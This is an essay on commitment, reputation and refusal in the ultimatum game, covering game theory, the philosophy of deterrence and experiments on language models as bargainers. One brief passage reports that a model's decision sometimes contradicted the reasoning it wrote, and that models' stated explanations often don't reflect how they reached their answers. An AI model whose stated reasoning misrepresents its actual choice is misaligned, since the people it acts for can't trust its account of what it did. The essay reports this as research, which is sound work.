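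These results don't determine how players will divide 10 dollars, because every accepted split distributes the whole sum, and so is efficient, and every split is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium. The results do support Frank's condition that others must be able to detect the preference. If other players can't observe an agent's preferences, they can't treat it better for having unusual ones.

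### What a refusal proves

A responder who has turned down low offers before may be stubborn or may be pretending to be. Suppose 10 percent of responders are stubborn and refuse every low offer. The other 90 percent are bluffers, who would rather have the money but refuse 30 percent of low offers to build a reputation with proposers.

Of 1,000 responders who receive a low offer, all 100 stubborn ones refuse, and so do 270 of the 900 bluffers. The chance that a refuser is stubborn is therefore 100 out of 370, or about 27 percent. If those 370 all receive another low offer, the 100 stubborn responders refuse again and so do 81 of the bluffers, which raises the chance to about 55 percent. A third refusal would raise it to about 80 percent. A single acceptance lowers it to zero, because a stubborn responder never accepts a low offer.

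The proposer mainly cares about the chance that the responder will refuse. At first, this is 37 percent, made up of the 10 percent who are stubborn and 30 percent of the rest. That is below the 44 percent needed to make a proposer offer 5 dollars instead of 1. After one refusal, the chance rises to about 49 percent, and the proposer offers 5. But if the next deal is the responder's last, or nobody will hear about it, a bluffer has no reason to refuse, so only the stubborn will. The chance of a second refusal is then only 27 percent, and the proposer needs to see two refusals before offering 5 dollars.

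A refusal is informative only because bluffers refuse less often than stubborn responders. Bluffers refuse less often because refusing means giving up something they want. If responders could just announce that they never take less than 5 dollars, every bluffer would announce it and the proposer would learn nothing. A refusal of one cent would not be much more informative.

The owner of a software agent could fake the cost of its refusals. An owner who controls both sides of a negotiation could have one agent make low offers and the other refuse them, creating a record of refusals without losing money. The owner could also build a real record and then replace the agent with one that accepts lower offers under the same name. To trust the record, a proposer would have to know that the past refusals were costly and that the same program, with the same instructions, will receive the next offer.

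### A reputation that runs out

The bluffers' refusal rate of 30 percent was an assumption. To work out how often they should refuse, game theorists use the chain-store game, which Selten introduced in 1978. A chain has shops in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local rival sees what happened in the earlier towns and decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival opens one, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts them both.

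In the twentieth and last town, a price war can't deter anybody else, so a self-interested chain shares the market. The rival in the nineteenth town can work out that a price war there wouldn't change what happens in the twentieth, so it opens too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the chain never fights. Selten called this a paradox because a sensible chain would seem likely to fight early to scare off later rivals.

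In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a little doubt about the chain's motives can change the outcome. If there is a small chance that the chain is the kind that always fights, an ordinary chain can gain by imitating that kind.

The same thing can happen to a responder who meets several proposers in turn. Suppose again that 10 percent of responders are stubborn, and that each proposer offers either 5 dollars or 1 and knows how the responder answered earlier offers. The last proposer knows that a bluffer will accept 1 dollar, so they offer 5 only if the chance that the responder is stubborn is above 4/9.

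Now suppose two proposers are left, and the first offers 1 dollar. In equilibrium, about 14 percent of bluffers refuse. If they all refused, the last proposer would learn nothing from a refusal and would also offer 1 dollar, so the bluffers would lose money by refusing. If none refused, a refusal would prove that the responder was stubborn, and every bluffer would gain by refusing. At the equilibrium rate, a refusal raises the chance that the responder is stubborn to exactly 4/9, which leaves the last proposer indifferent between offering 1 dollar and making the fair offer. It makes the fair offer a quarter of the time, so a bluffer expects 2 dollars in total whether it refuses or accepts.

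Even so, the first of those two proposers faces only a 22.5 percent chance of refusal and makes the low offer. With three proposers left, the bluffer has more at stake, so the chance of refusal rises to about 51 percent, and the first proposer offers 5 dollars without having seen the responder refuse anything. With n proposers left, the next one makes the fair offer if the chance that the responder is stubborn is above (4/9)ⁿ. If n is 10, this threshold is only about 3 in 10,000.

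A responder with many deals ahead of it can get fair offers even if hardly anyone is really stubborn. Its reputation is worth less as the end approaches, because fewer offers remain. A software agent that expects to handle thousands of deals is in a much better position than one built for a single sale, as long as proposers can see its record.

People seem to imitate stubborn responders. In 2003, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher ran ultimatum games in which proposers could see what the responder had accepted or refused with other people. Responders had higher acceptance thresholds when this record was visible. But their thresholds were above zero even when proposers could not see it, which suggests that some people were truly willing to refuse.

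### When either side might be stubborn

Many negotiations involve repeated offers from both parties, and either party could be stubborn. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) analyses this situation, building on a 1991 result of Myerson's for negotiations in which only one party might be stubborn. In that case, if the parties can make offers in quick succession, the other party agrees to the stubborn demand almost immediately, however unlikely it was that the demand was sincere. In the one-shot ultimatum game, by contrast, a 1 percent chance of stubbornness is far too small to affect the offer.

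In Abreu and Gul's model, a stubborn player always demands the same share and refuses anything less. A rational player wants the best deal it can get, but loses value through delay. If the two players' demands add up to more than the total, a rational player that shows any flexibility reveals that it is not stubborn and ends up in Myerson's situation, where it has to give in. Levin (2006), in lecture notes also called *Bargaining and Reputation*, remarks that revealing rationality basically means admitting defeat. Rational players therefore imitate stubborn ones, and each waits for the other to concede.

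How quickly each side concedes depends on what makes the other willing to wait. Suppose side 1 demands a share α₁ and side 2 demands α₂. Side 2 could concede now and get 1 − α₁. Waiting costs it r₂(1 − α₁) per unit of time, where r₂ is its discount rate, the rate at which delay reduces the value of a deal to it. If side 1 concedes first, side 2 gains the difference between its own demand and what it would have got by conceding, which is α₁ + α₂ − 1. Side 2 is indifferent between waiting and conceding if side 1 concedes at the rate

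λ₁ = r₂(1 − α₁) / (α₁ + α₂ − 1).

The formula for side 2 is the same with the numbers swapped. Each side's concession rate depends on how impatient its opponent is, because the rate has to give the opponent just enough reason to keep waiting.

Suppose both sides demand 60 percent and each day of delay reduces the value of a deal by 1 percent. Each side concedes at a rate of 2 percent per day (0.01 × 0.4 / 0.2). Only rational players concede, so the longer a side holds out, the more likely it is to be stubborn. If the chance that it is stubborn starts at 10 percent, it reaches 100 percent after about 115 days. If the chance starts at 1 percent, this takes about 230 days.

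But in equilibrium, both sides must become known for certain to be stubborn at the same time. If only one side were known to be stubborn on day 115, a rational opponent would have no reason to keep waiting and would give in at once. Expecting this, the first side would stop conceding shortly before that day, and the equilibrium in which both sides wait would break down.

The less plausible side therefore has to catch up at the very beginning, so it gives in immediately with probability 0.9. If it doesn't, the chance that it is stubborn rises from 0.01 to 0.01/0.1, or 10 percent, the same as its opponent's. The 0.9 includes the 1 percent of cases in which the side is stubborn and can't give in, so a rational player on that side concedes immediately about 91 percent of the time.

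In the model, a rational player expects 58 percent of the total on the more plausible side and 40 percent on the less plausible side. A truly stubborn player expects about 58 percent on the more plausible side, nearly the same as a bluffer, and about 39 percent on the less plausible side, slightly less than if it had been free to concede. Both stubborn players are equally committed, so the difference of 19 percentage points comes entirely from what their opponents believed before the bargaining began.

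Asking for less can partly offset this disadvantage. If the less plausible side demanded 50 percent instead of 60, and its opponent still thought it had a 1 percent chance of being stubborn, it would give in immediately about 82 percent of the time instead of 90. With a smaller gap between the demands, the opponent gains less by waiting, so this side has to concede faster to keep the opponent indifferent between waiting and conceding. Its rational players have then all conceded sooner, so holding out convinces the opponent more quickly that this side is stubborn.

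If both sides seem equally likely to be stubborn, neither gives in at the start. When each demands 60 percent, each rational player expects only 40 percent, and the remaining 20 percent is lost to delay. But if each side has a 10 percent chance of being stubborn, they fail to reach a deal only when both are, which happens 1 percent of the time.

Abreu and Gul show that who makes offers when doesn't matter much, provided both sides can make them frequently. They also show that if stubborn players might make many different demands, the delay disappears as stubbornness becomes extremely unlikely on both sides, and patience determines the shares. If one side discounts the future half as fast as the other, it gets two thirds.

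Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the model in a laboratory by adding players who were obstinate in their demands. As the theory predicts, other participants imitated them. Some instead opened with demands that accommodated the obstinate players. But participants made aggressive demands more often, and held out longer before agreeing, than the theory predicts. A software agent bargaining with people could therefore face longer stand-offs than the concession rates imply, even when both sides are bluffing.

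## Whether it is irrational to carry out a refusal that has failed to deter

Suppose a responder has committed itself to refusing anything under 5 dollars out of 10, and the proposer offers 1 dollar anyway. The responder feels no anger and wants only money. No contract penalises acceptance, and no later proposer will hear what it did. Refusing would now cost it a dollar, and it is too late for the commitment to bring a better offer.

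The proposer can foresee this moment, so whether a failed commitment is worth keeping affects whether anyone will believe it in the first place.

Philosophers have mostly argued about this problem using nuclear deterrence. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because its rival would probably discover a bluff through leaks or espionage. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent civilians. The nation therefore has a strong reason to form the intention and a conclusive moral reason not to carry it out. Kavka is mainly interested in this moral conflict. No lives are at stake when a responder turns down a dollar, but the responder also has a reason to form an intention that it will have no reason to carry out.

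### Gauthier's argument

David Gauthier defended carrying out such threats in a 1984 paper, *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality*. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, sets out the argument in steps. Applied to the ultimatum game, it comes to this:

1. A responder with a disposition to refuse low offers can expect to earn more than one without it, because proposers can tell the difference.
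2. It is rational to adopt the disposition that one can expect to earn the most from.
3. If it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it.

It follows that refusing 1 dollar is rational, even though the refusal itself gains nothing.

The argument depends mostly on the premise about acting on a disposition. Gauthier supports it by holding that nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational. If refusing were irrational, a rational responder couldn't intend to refuse. But forming that intention is rational because it brings better offers, so Gauthier concludes that refusing must be rational too. MacIntosh remarks that this looks like arguing that something must be true because it would be useful if it were.

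*Nuclear Intentions* (Dworkin, 1985) describes how philosophers disagreed on this question. Dworkin and Gauthier held that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification. Kavka and David Lewis held that whether a threat is justified and whether carrying it out is justified are logically independent questions.

### Bluffing and the toxin puzzle

One objection to the premise that refusers earn more is that bluffers would earn even more. A responder who only seemed disposed to refuse would get the same good offers and could also accept the bad ones. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, makes this point about people who seem trustworthy but secretly break their promises when they can. Kavka also thinks that bluffing is generally promising, and therefore that few real cases require a sincere intention.

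According to Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Gauthier replied that people are too "translucent" to hide their intentions reliably. The first premise therefore depends on what proposers can detect. If they could not tell a sincere refuser from a bluffer, both would get the same offers, and the sincere refuser would lose a dollar by refusing whenever the offer was low.

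A rational agent may also be unable to adopt the disposition, even if adopting it would be rational. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a brain scanner detects the intention, the money will be in your account hours before you are due to drink, and you are then free to change your mind.

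A day's illness is worth enduring for a million dollars, so you would like to intend to drink. But you know that by tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. If you plan to change your mind after midnight, you don't intend to drink. The billionaire's contract also rules out hypnosis and outside incentives, such as a promise to give your fortune to a political party you dislike if you don't drink.

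Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly under our control. We can't believe whatever we like, because our beliefs depend on our evidence, and our intentions similarly depend on our reasons for acting. A responder that knows it will have no reason to refuse 1 dollar therefore can't become a refuser just by deciding to.

The agent could change the situation with a penalty, or it could change itself. In his paper on deterrence, Kavka lists three kinds of agent to whom a defender could hand over retaliation: people known to want revenge, machines programmed to retaliate automatically, and the defender's own future self after a deliberate change of values. The owner of a software agent can use the second kind, by programming it to refuse 1 dollar whether or not it finds refusal reasonable. But an agent that decides afresh how to respond to each offer is in the same position as the person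 in Kavka's toxin puzzle.

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, answers that a rational person would drink the toxin. He imagines that you could have yourself tied to a couch before midnight, with a tube in your mouth and a timer to release the toxin in the morning. If the billionaire accepted this as proof of your intention, the million would be worth a miserable night as well as a day's illness. Deciding to drink, and then drinking, gets you the same million without the miserable night. Gauthier thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

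His opponents can agree that this is a good sort of person to be. They deny that it makes drinking the toxin rational.

### Rational irrationality

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines a man whose house is being robbed. The robber threatens to shoot the man's children one by one unless he hands over the gold in his safe, and will probably kill the whole family whatever the man does. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He tells the robber that he loves his children and that the robber should therefore kill them. Threats are now useless, and the robber's best choice is to flee.

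It was rational for the man to take the drug, even though he acts irrationally under its influence. Parfit calls this rational irrationality. He uses it to reject the idea that if it was rational to acquire a motive and would be irrational to lose it, acting on it must be rational.

Gauthier replied that the man's crazy behaviour is rational because it convinces the robber that threats won't work. In his later paper, Parfit changes the example to remove that benefit. The robber sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does. The man then burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. This achieves nothing, but Gauthier has to call it rational because it results from a useful disposition, which Parfit finds very hard to believe.

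A responder who refuses 1 dollar is much less crazy than this, but Parfit's analysis applies to it too. The disposition to refuse brings better offers when the proposer detects it, and an actual refusal is an unwelcome side effect of that disposition.

Lewis (1984), in *Devil's bargains and the real world*, reaches the same conclusion more directly. Gauthier had said that anyone who accepts a deterrent policy can't consistently reject the actions it requires. Lewis answers that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, so it is consistent to call one right and the other wrong.

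Gauthier also argued that agents do better if they believe his theory, since they can then commit themselves more easily. Parfit, following an objection by Shelly Kagan, replies that this is no evidence that the theory is true. On the standard theory, an act is rational only if it is the best one for the agent. If that is true, Gauthier's theory is false, however useful it would be to believe it. If the standard theory is false, then its implication that we should believe Gauthier's theory doesn't support Gauthier's theory.

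Mark Vorobej raised a different problem, which MacIntosh develops. Even if acts inherit their rationality from dispositions, the responder gains by being disposed to refuse only until the low offer arrives. After that, it gains by being disposed to accept. It should therefore change its disposition and take the dollar, and a proposer can foresee this.

Gauthier answers that the responder already allowed for the chance of failure when it chose the disposition, so it would be a mistake to count it again. MacIntosh objects that the circumstances have changed, since success was still possible when the responder chose and now only the loss is left. He instead defends retaliation by arguing that it can be rational to change one's preferences if doing so serves one's current preferences. A responder that came to prefer refusing would then be doing what it wanted when it refused, much like Frank's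 angry person.

### Gauthier changes his mind

By 1994, Gauthier had withdrawn part of his defence of threats. He now held that it is rational to honour a commitment only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never made one.

Many promises pass this test. In Gauthier's example, a farmer whose crops ripen first gets a neighbour's help by sincerely promising to help in return. When the neighbour's crops ripen, helping him is a burden, but the farmer is still better off if he keeps his promise than if he had promised nothing and harvested alone.

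If our responder had never committed itself, the proposer would have offered 1 dollar and the responder would have taken it. Carrying out the failed threat leaves it with nothing, so it is worse off for having made the threat. Gauthier therefore concludes that it isn't rational to carry out a single failed threat, and that a rational agent who realises this can't sincerely make such a threat.

Gauthier makes an exception for policies, such as a firm's policy of retaliating against competitors who cut their prices. Suppose a software agent bargains over 10 dollars with each of ten proposers. Its policy of refusing low offers brings it nine offers of 5 dollars and one of 1 dollar. If it refuses the low offer, it earns 45 dollars in total. Without the policy, it would have received ten offers of 1 dollar and earned 10 dollars. The agent is better off keeping the policy than never having had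 one, so by Gauthier's test it is rational to refuse the dollar.

The test also limits how much an agent can threaten to lose. Suppose an eleventh and final deal is worth 1,000 dollars, and the proposer offers 100. If the agent refuses, it finishes with 45 dollars, whereas an agent without the policy would have finished with 110. Refusing now fails Gauthier's test, and since the agent could have foreseen this, it can't sincerely threaten to refuse in so large a deal. Gauthier calls a threat "apocalyptic" if carrying it out would bring disaster on the person who made it, and says that no rational policy can include one. The agent's record in small deals is therefore poor evidence of what it will do in a large one.

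Parfit attacks a similar view, which Gauthier held elsewhere, by asking why past benefits should matter. He imagines two people on a desert island, one of whom keeps threatening to set off a bomb in order to enslave the other. The second man protects himself by becoming disposed to ignore threats, and this once saved his life. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless the second gives him a coconut. Rescuers have just landed, so the second man will soon be free if he gives it up. It would be absurd for him to die because ignoring threats had benefited him in the past.

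The agent with ten deals is in a milder version of this position if the low offer comes last. It has already earned its 45 dollars and will keep them whether or not it accepts that offer.

### Deciding before or after the offer

Decision theorists disagree about this case. Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act that will cause the best results given its current situation. Once the responder has seen an offer of 1 dollar, nothing it does can change the offer, so it accepts. It also accepts under evidential decision theory, in which an agent chooses the act that would be the best evidence of good results. The responder already knows the offer, so refusing wouldn't be evidence of a better one.

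Other theories have the agent choose a whole policy. Under updateless decision theory, the responder follows the policy it would have judged best before seeing the offer. Functional decision theory leads to a similar result by treating the choice as the output of a procedure. If the proposer predicted the responder by working through the same procedure, that procedure also influenced the offer.

Suppose the proposer predicts correctly 90 percent of the time whether a responder would refuse 1 dollar. It offers 5 dollars if it expects a refusal and 1 dollar if it expects acceptance. A responder whose policy is to refuse gets 5 dollars in 90 percent of games and nothing in the rest, an average of 4.50 dollars. A responder whose policy is to accept gets 1 dollar in 90 percent of games and 5 dollars in the rest, an average of 1.40 dollars.

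If the proposer is right with probability p, the refuser averages 5p and the accepter averages p + 5(1 − p). These are equal when p is 5/9, or about 55.6 percent. Below that accuracy, the refuser averages less than the accepter. The same calculation gives the accuracy with which proposers had to read faces for a hot temper to be an advantage.

The required accuracy rises if the low offer is less insulting, since the refuser then gives up more each time the proposer gets it wrong:

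| Low offer | Refuser's average at 90% accuracy | Accepter's average at 90% accuracy | Accuracy at which refusing stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.50 | 1.40 | 55.6% |
| 2 | 4.50 | 2.30 | 62.5% |
| 3 | 4.50 | 3.20 | 71.4% |
| 4 | 4.50 | 4.10 | 83.3% |

The proposer may also miss refusers and mistake accepters for refusers at different rates. Wapner treats the two kinds of error separately in an analysis of the toxin puzzle with an imperfect lie detector, and gives current estimates of 70 to 80 percent accuracy for both true and false statements. If proposers identified both refusers and accepters with 75 percent accuracy, refusing 1 dollar would still pay, with refusers averaging 3.75 dollars and accepters 2.00. But if proposers recognised every refuser and also mistook every accepter for one, both would get 5 dollars every time, so refusers gain an advantage only if accepters can't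 easily pass for them.

Accurate predictions also won't help if refusers are too rare. Suppose only 5 percent of responders would refuse 1 dollar. When a proposer who is right 90 percent of the time predicts a refusal, the responder will actually refuse only about 32 percent of the time. That is below the 44 percent needed to make the fair offer worthwhile, so the proposer offers 1 dollar to everyone. At this accuracy, the proposer acts on its predictions only if refusers make up between about 8 and 88 percent of responders.

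A causal decision theorist can accept all of these figures. Before the proposer makes its prediction, a responder that follows causal decision theory would pay up to 3.10 dollars, the difference between 4.50 and 1.40, for a device that forced it to refuse. But it won't refuse without the device. A responder that chooses by policy gets the same benefit without paying for a device, provided the proposer can tell that it chooses this way.

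The two kinds of theory disagree only about the 10 percent of games in which the refuser gets a low offer. The policy theorist refuses, because proposers would usually predict that an agent that accepts in those games is an accepter. If the offer didn't depend on a prediction, perhaps because a machine drew it at random, refusing couldn't have improved it, and a policy theorist would take the dollar too. People seem to draw a similar distinction, since they refuse less often when a computer generates the offer.

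### Three meanings of "irrational"

Part of this dispute arises because people use "irrational" for different faults. One is acting against one's own preferences, as Parfit's drugged man does when he burns manuscripts he wants to keep.

An act may instead reduce the agent's material payoff. An envious responder who turns down 2 dollars loses money but gets the outcome it prefers. Calling this irrational assumes that an agent should care only about money.

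Gauthier and Parfit disagree about a refusal that is against the agent's interest only at the moment of refusing. A responder that wants only money, and refuses $1 under a policy that earns $4.50 on average, does worse from that point on than if it had accepted. But responders with this policy earn more than those without it. Parfit would call the policy rational and the refusal irrational, while a policy theorist would say that refusing is part of following the policy.

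If an agent changed its preferences, as MacIntosh suggests, carrying out the refusal would still lose it money but would no longer go against its interest. Lewis doubts that this fully solves the problem. If you implant a desire to retaliate that doesn't fit with your other desires, he says, then retaliating is rational only in a minimal sense, because it satisfies that one desire but doesn't serve your desires as a whole.

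The proposer doesn't need to settle whether refusing is rational. If it expects the responder to refuse 1 dollar, it does better by offering 5, even if it is convinced that refusing would be irrational. The question affects the offer only if the proposer predicts the responder's choice by asking what a rational agent would do. A proposer that has tested the responder, or knows how it works, can predict its choice without a theory of rationality.

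### Building an agent that insists on fairness

A designer could therefore skip the argument about rationality and build an agent that always refuses an unfair split if refusing would deprive the other side of its gain. The agent would refuse even if the proposer had already irrevocably committed to the offer, so that accepting would earn the agent money and refusing could not change the offer.

Such an agent is attractive because it might prevent an arms race. If responders give in to whoever commits first, a proposer that commits to offering 1 dollar earns 9. Designers then have a reason to build agents that commit faster and more firmly than their rivals. But if the responder refuses unfair offers regardless, the same commitment earns the proposer nothing, and a better commitment device wouldn't help.

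This works only if designers of proposers expect their agents to meet enough of these responders. Committing to offer 1 dollar stops paying once more than four in nine responders insist on fairness, the same 44 percent threshold as before. If designers don't know that such responders are common, they will build greedy proposers anyway, and both sides will lose money when those proposers meet these responders.

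Refusing a committed proposer's offer is therefore a loss, and it can be worthwhile only if it affects what other people build. If the unfair offer comes from a simple pricing program that nobody will ever revise, refusing it deters no one.

A more serious objection is that the two sides may disagree about what is fair. Suppose two business partners put in 7,000 and 3,000 dollars and made a profit of 10,000. The larger investor's agent divides profits in proportion to investment and offers 3,000. The other agent divides them equally and refuses anything below 5,000. Neither demands more than its own standard allows, but both get nothing. Agreeing on an equal split is even harder when the agents are bargaining over things other than money, such as delivery dates or access to data, because they must first agree on how much each item is worth to each side.

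Designers might also compete over definitions of fairness. An owner who can't gain by committing an agent to keep 7,000 dollars might gain by giving it a principle under which 7,000 is its fair share. This won't work if the other agent holds firmly to its own standard, but then both sides lose as much from an honest disagreement as from a cynical one. Even a tiny difference can prevent a deal, since an agent that insists on exactly 5 dollars will refuse 4.99. It could limit the loss by refusing slightly unfair offers only some of the time.

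## What language models do when offered an unfair split

A language model might refuse 1 dollar out of 10 without being told to, because it learns from human writing, in which people often turn down insulting offers. This would help its owner only if the model refused consistently and proposers knew that it did. Researchers have tested models as responders and as punishers, and found many refusals but little consistency.

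### Asking for the lowest acceptable offer

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) asked six language models for the lowest share of a sum that a responder should accept. The sum was $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000, and the proposer was either a person or another AI model. In some versions the model answered for itself, and in others it advised a person. Araujo and Uhlig asked each question 50 times, each time in a new conversation.

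| Model | Mean lowest acceptable share |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.7% |

GPT-5 mini would accept as little as 3 cents out of 10 dollars, while Mistral 7B requires nearly half. The average minimum for humans is about 27 percent.

These averages don't show how much some models' thresholds shifted. Araujo and Uhlig estimate that Gemma's threshold fell from about 20 percent of 10 dollars to about 3 percent of 10,000 dollars. Llama 3.2's threshold was half of any sum when it advised a person facing another AI. When it answered for itself against another AI, its threshold was 23 percent of 10 dollars and almost nothing of 10,000 dollars.

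Llama 3.3 moved in the opposite direction. When it answered for itself against another AI, the smallest share it would accept rose from about 2 percent of 10 dollars to about 53 percent of 10,000 dollars. When the proposer was a person, its minimum for 10,000 dollars was close to zero.

A proposer can't test a model with small sums and assume it will treat large ones the same way. Gauthier's argument about large losses gives a reason for thresholds to fall as the stake rises. Gemma's did, but Llama 3.3's rose steeply against another AI. The stake hardly affected GPT-5 mini or Mistral, though Mistral's answers varied a good deal between conversations.

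The same models also played the proposer, and some were very generous. Llama 3.3, acting for itself, offered another AI about 92 percent of 10 dollars, although its own acceptance threshold in that situation was 2 percent. Mistral advised one person to keep 1 dollar and give the AI responder 9. Many of the models' explanations mentioned the risk of refusal, but Araujo and Uhlig warn that such explanations don't reliably show how a model reached its answer. They suspect that training models to be helpful and polite produced the generosity. If so, the responder's toughness didn't produce these good offers, and it might not get them from a proposer like GPT-5 mini, which offered 7.5 percent on average.

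### Stating a threshold and acting on it

In the Jena experiment, the number a student entered determined which offers were accepted. Araujo and Uhlig's models only answered a question; they never received an offer, and nothing bound them to their answers. The answers show how a model describes a good policy and how much that description changes with the question's wording, but not whether the model would follow that policy.

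Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, had 40 agents simulated with Llama 3.3 70B respond to actual offers of between 10 and 100 tokens from a proposer who had 100. Without further instructions, the agents began to accept when the offer rose above 30. Araujo and Uhlig estimated that the same model's stated threshold for a split of 100 dollars was about 4 percent against a person and 19 percent against an AI. The two experiments also used different wording, so the gap may not be due only to the agents facing a real choice. Still, a proposer who relied on the stated threshold would have offered these agents too little.

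A model's decision can contradict the explanation in the same answer. In the bargaining experiments in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes tried to accept deals that would lose it money, although it had the figure for its own costs or for the good's value to it. In 11 of these cases, its written explanation recommended refusing. Refusing would have been the profitable choice even without a commitment to refuse.

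To find out why models refuse offers below a threshold, Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, changed the payoff for refusing. Twelve openly available models received a fixed series of offers between 10 and 50 points out of 100. Refusing earned nothing in one version, as usual, and 40 points in the other, where a responder interested only in points should have refused anything lower than 40.

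Only one of the twelve models, a version of DeepSeek-R1, put its threshold where the payoffs required. It was also the only one that its developers had trained to reason before answering. It refused offers of 10 to 37 more than 95 percent of the time and accepted offers of 40 or more. Two models moved their thresholds part of the way, two lowered them, and three didn't move them. Qwen3-32B had no threshold in the ordinary game. When refusing paid 40, it began to refuse offers up to 30 but still accepted 33 and 37. Bin Tareaf points out that 30 is close to people's usual threshold, and takes this as a sign that the model had memorised the human result. The other three models showed no clear threshold when refusing paid 40. One of them, Qwen3-8B, accepted every offer, even 10 points.

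A refusal from one of these models may therefore reflect a concern for fairness, a pattern copied from published experiments, or a misreading of the payoffs. The cause may not matter to a proposer as long as the refusals are predictable, but it affects how the model will respond when the game changes. For example, a model that has memorised a threshold for refusing splits of 100 points may have no threshold for refusing delivery dates.

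Two other models in the test, Qwen1.5 and Gemma-2, refused nearly every offer in the ordinary game, even an equal split. Such a responder is as firm as any commitment device could make it, but it gains nothing by refusing, because a proposer who gets 0 whether it offers 1 dollar or 5 has no reason to offer 5. Refusing low offers helps a responder only if proposers can also rely on it to accept fair ones.

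### Paying to punish

Some models seem very willing to lose points to punish unfairness. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with people in a game where one player divides 30 points with another. An observer, who has 10 points and no stake in the division, can give up between 0 and 9 of them, depending on the round, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The study covered 4,068 simulated agents and 1,159 adults.

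All four models punished more often than people did. The odds that OpenAI's o3-mini would punish were about 12 times the human odds, and DeepSeek-R1's were about 45 times. People punished more as the division became more unequal, and less as punishment became more expensive. The models' rate of punishment jumped between 15–15 and 16–14, then stayed about the same up to 20–10. The cost of punishing generally affected the models' choices less than people's, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more.

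A responder that behaved this way in the ultimatum game would get excellent offers from anyone who knew about it. The proposer would do best to offer 15 points out of 30, since the responder would refuse 14 at almost any loss to itself. But the points in the experiment were only numbers in a prompt, so a model lost nothing real by giving up 9 of them. Its owner might instruct it differently before letting it negotiate with real money.

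After seeing the division, each participant rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were. When Liu and colleagues left out these ratings, both people and models punished less. The change affected GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 more than it affected people, and o3-mini about as much. A responder's willingness to accept a loss may therefore depend on whether it has just been asked to rate its feelings.

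Frequent punishment doesn't necessarily make other agents cooperate more either. Bin Tareaf also had groups of four agents contribute points to a common pool, with an option to pay 1 point to remove 3 from another member. In the comparison experiment with humans, this option raised contributions. The typical language model bought punishment in 97 percent of its runs, but in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, final-round contributions were lower than without the option. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment.

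### How easily the threshold moves

Fan and colleagues tried several ways of changing which offers Llama 3.3 would accept. The simplest was to tell the model that it was altruistic. It then accepted offers of only 10 tokens instead of waiting for more than 30.

They also put six worked examples in the prompt, each showing a responder's reasoning and decision. They moved the threshold from roughly 10 tokens to 40 by changing how many examples ended in acceptance.

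A third method, called steering, changed the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) instead of the prompt. Fan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from these activations whether the model would accept an offer. The classifier gave them a direction in which to push the activations, and they varied the strength of the push to aim for thresholds between 30 and 60 tokens. With a threshold of 60, the model would refuse an equal split, which envy alone could never make a person do.

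In a separate test with gambles, steering gave finer control than simple prompts. Telling the model to be "barely" inclined to take risks changed nothing, while "slightly" made it accept very poor gambles. Steering had a smaller advantage in the ultimatum game because the worked examples also moved the threshold gradually.

Emotions have a similar effect. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered models every unfair whole-dollar split of sums from 5 to 15 dollars. They made the models "sad" or "disgusted", either by describing the emotion in the prompt or by steering. Most models then refused more unfair offers than in a neutral state, as people do in similar experiments, but one version of Olmo3-7B showed smaller changes or refused fewer. In separate gambling tests, their main model never gambled after a prompt describing even mild fear, while steering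 changed its behavior more gradually.

Frank's argument relied on anger being hard to switch on and off. In these experiments, anyone who could write the prompt could supply the emotion. An owner could add text that made an agent more likely to refuse, then remove it whenever it became inconvenient.

However, telling a model to bargain hard doesn't guarantee that it will. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, ran 2,700 bargaining games in which six models played greedy, fair or selfless characters. They expected a greedy proposer to keep at least 70 percent of 10 dollars and a greedy responder to hold out for at least 60 percent. Two agents that both met this standard could never agree, but greedy pairs reached a deal 93.7 percent of the time, so at least one agent in each of those deals must have settled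 for less than its character called for. Each game lasted up to five rounds, so an early refusal only led to another offer. The agents gave in even though they had less to lose by refusing than a responder who gets a single offer.

It is probably easier to make a model accept a low offer, because its owner could remove its reluctance with a single sentence in the prompt. According to the summary of earlier research in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), models tend to refuse low offers unless the prompt tells them to act purely as maximisers, though results vary with the model and the wording.

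Better reasoning may also weaken a model's willingness to refuse at a loss. Tak and colleagues found that models that reason before answering tend to maximise expected money in gambles unless told otherwise. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the two reasoning models were more sensitive to the cost of punishment than the other two, but less sensitive than people. Such models may find it as hard to seem obstinate as Schelling's sophisticated negotiator does. But the evidence is thin and comes from models that newer ones have overtaken. A search of preprints in December 2026 found no ultimatum experiment on GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4.

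### What a proposer could rely on

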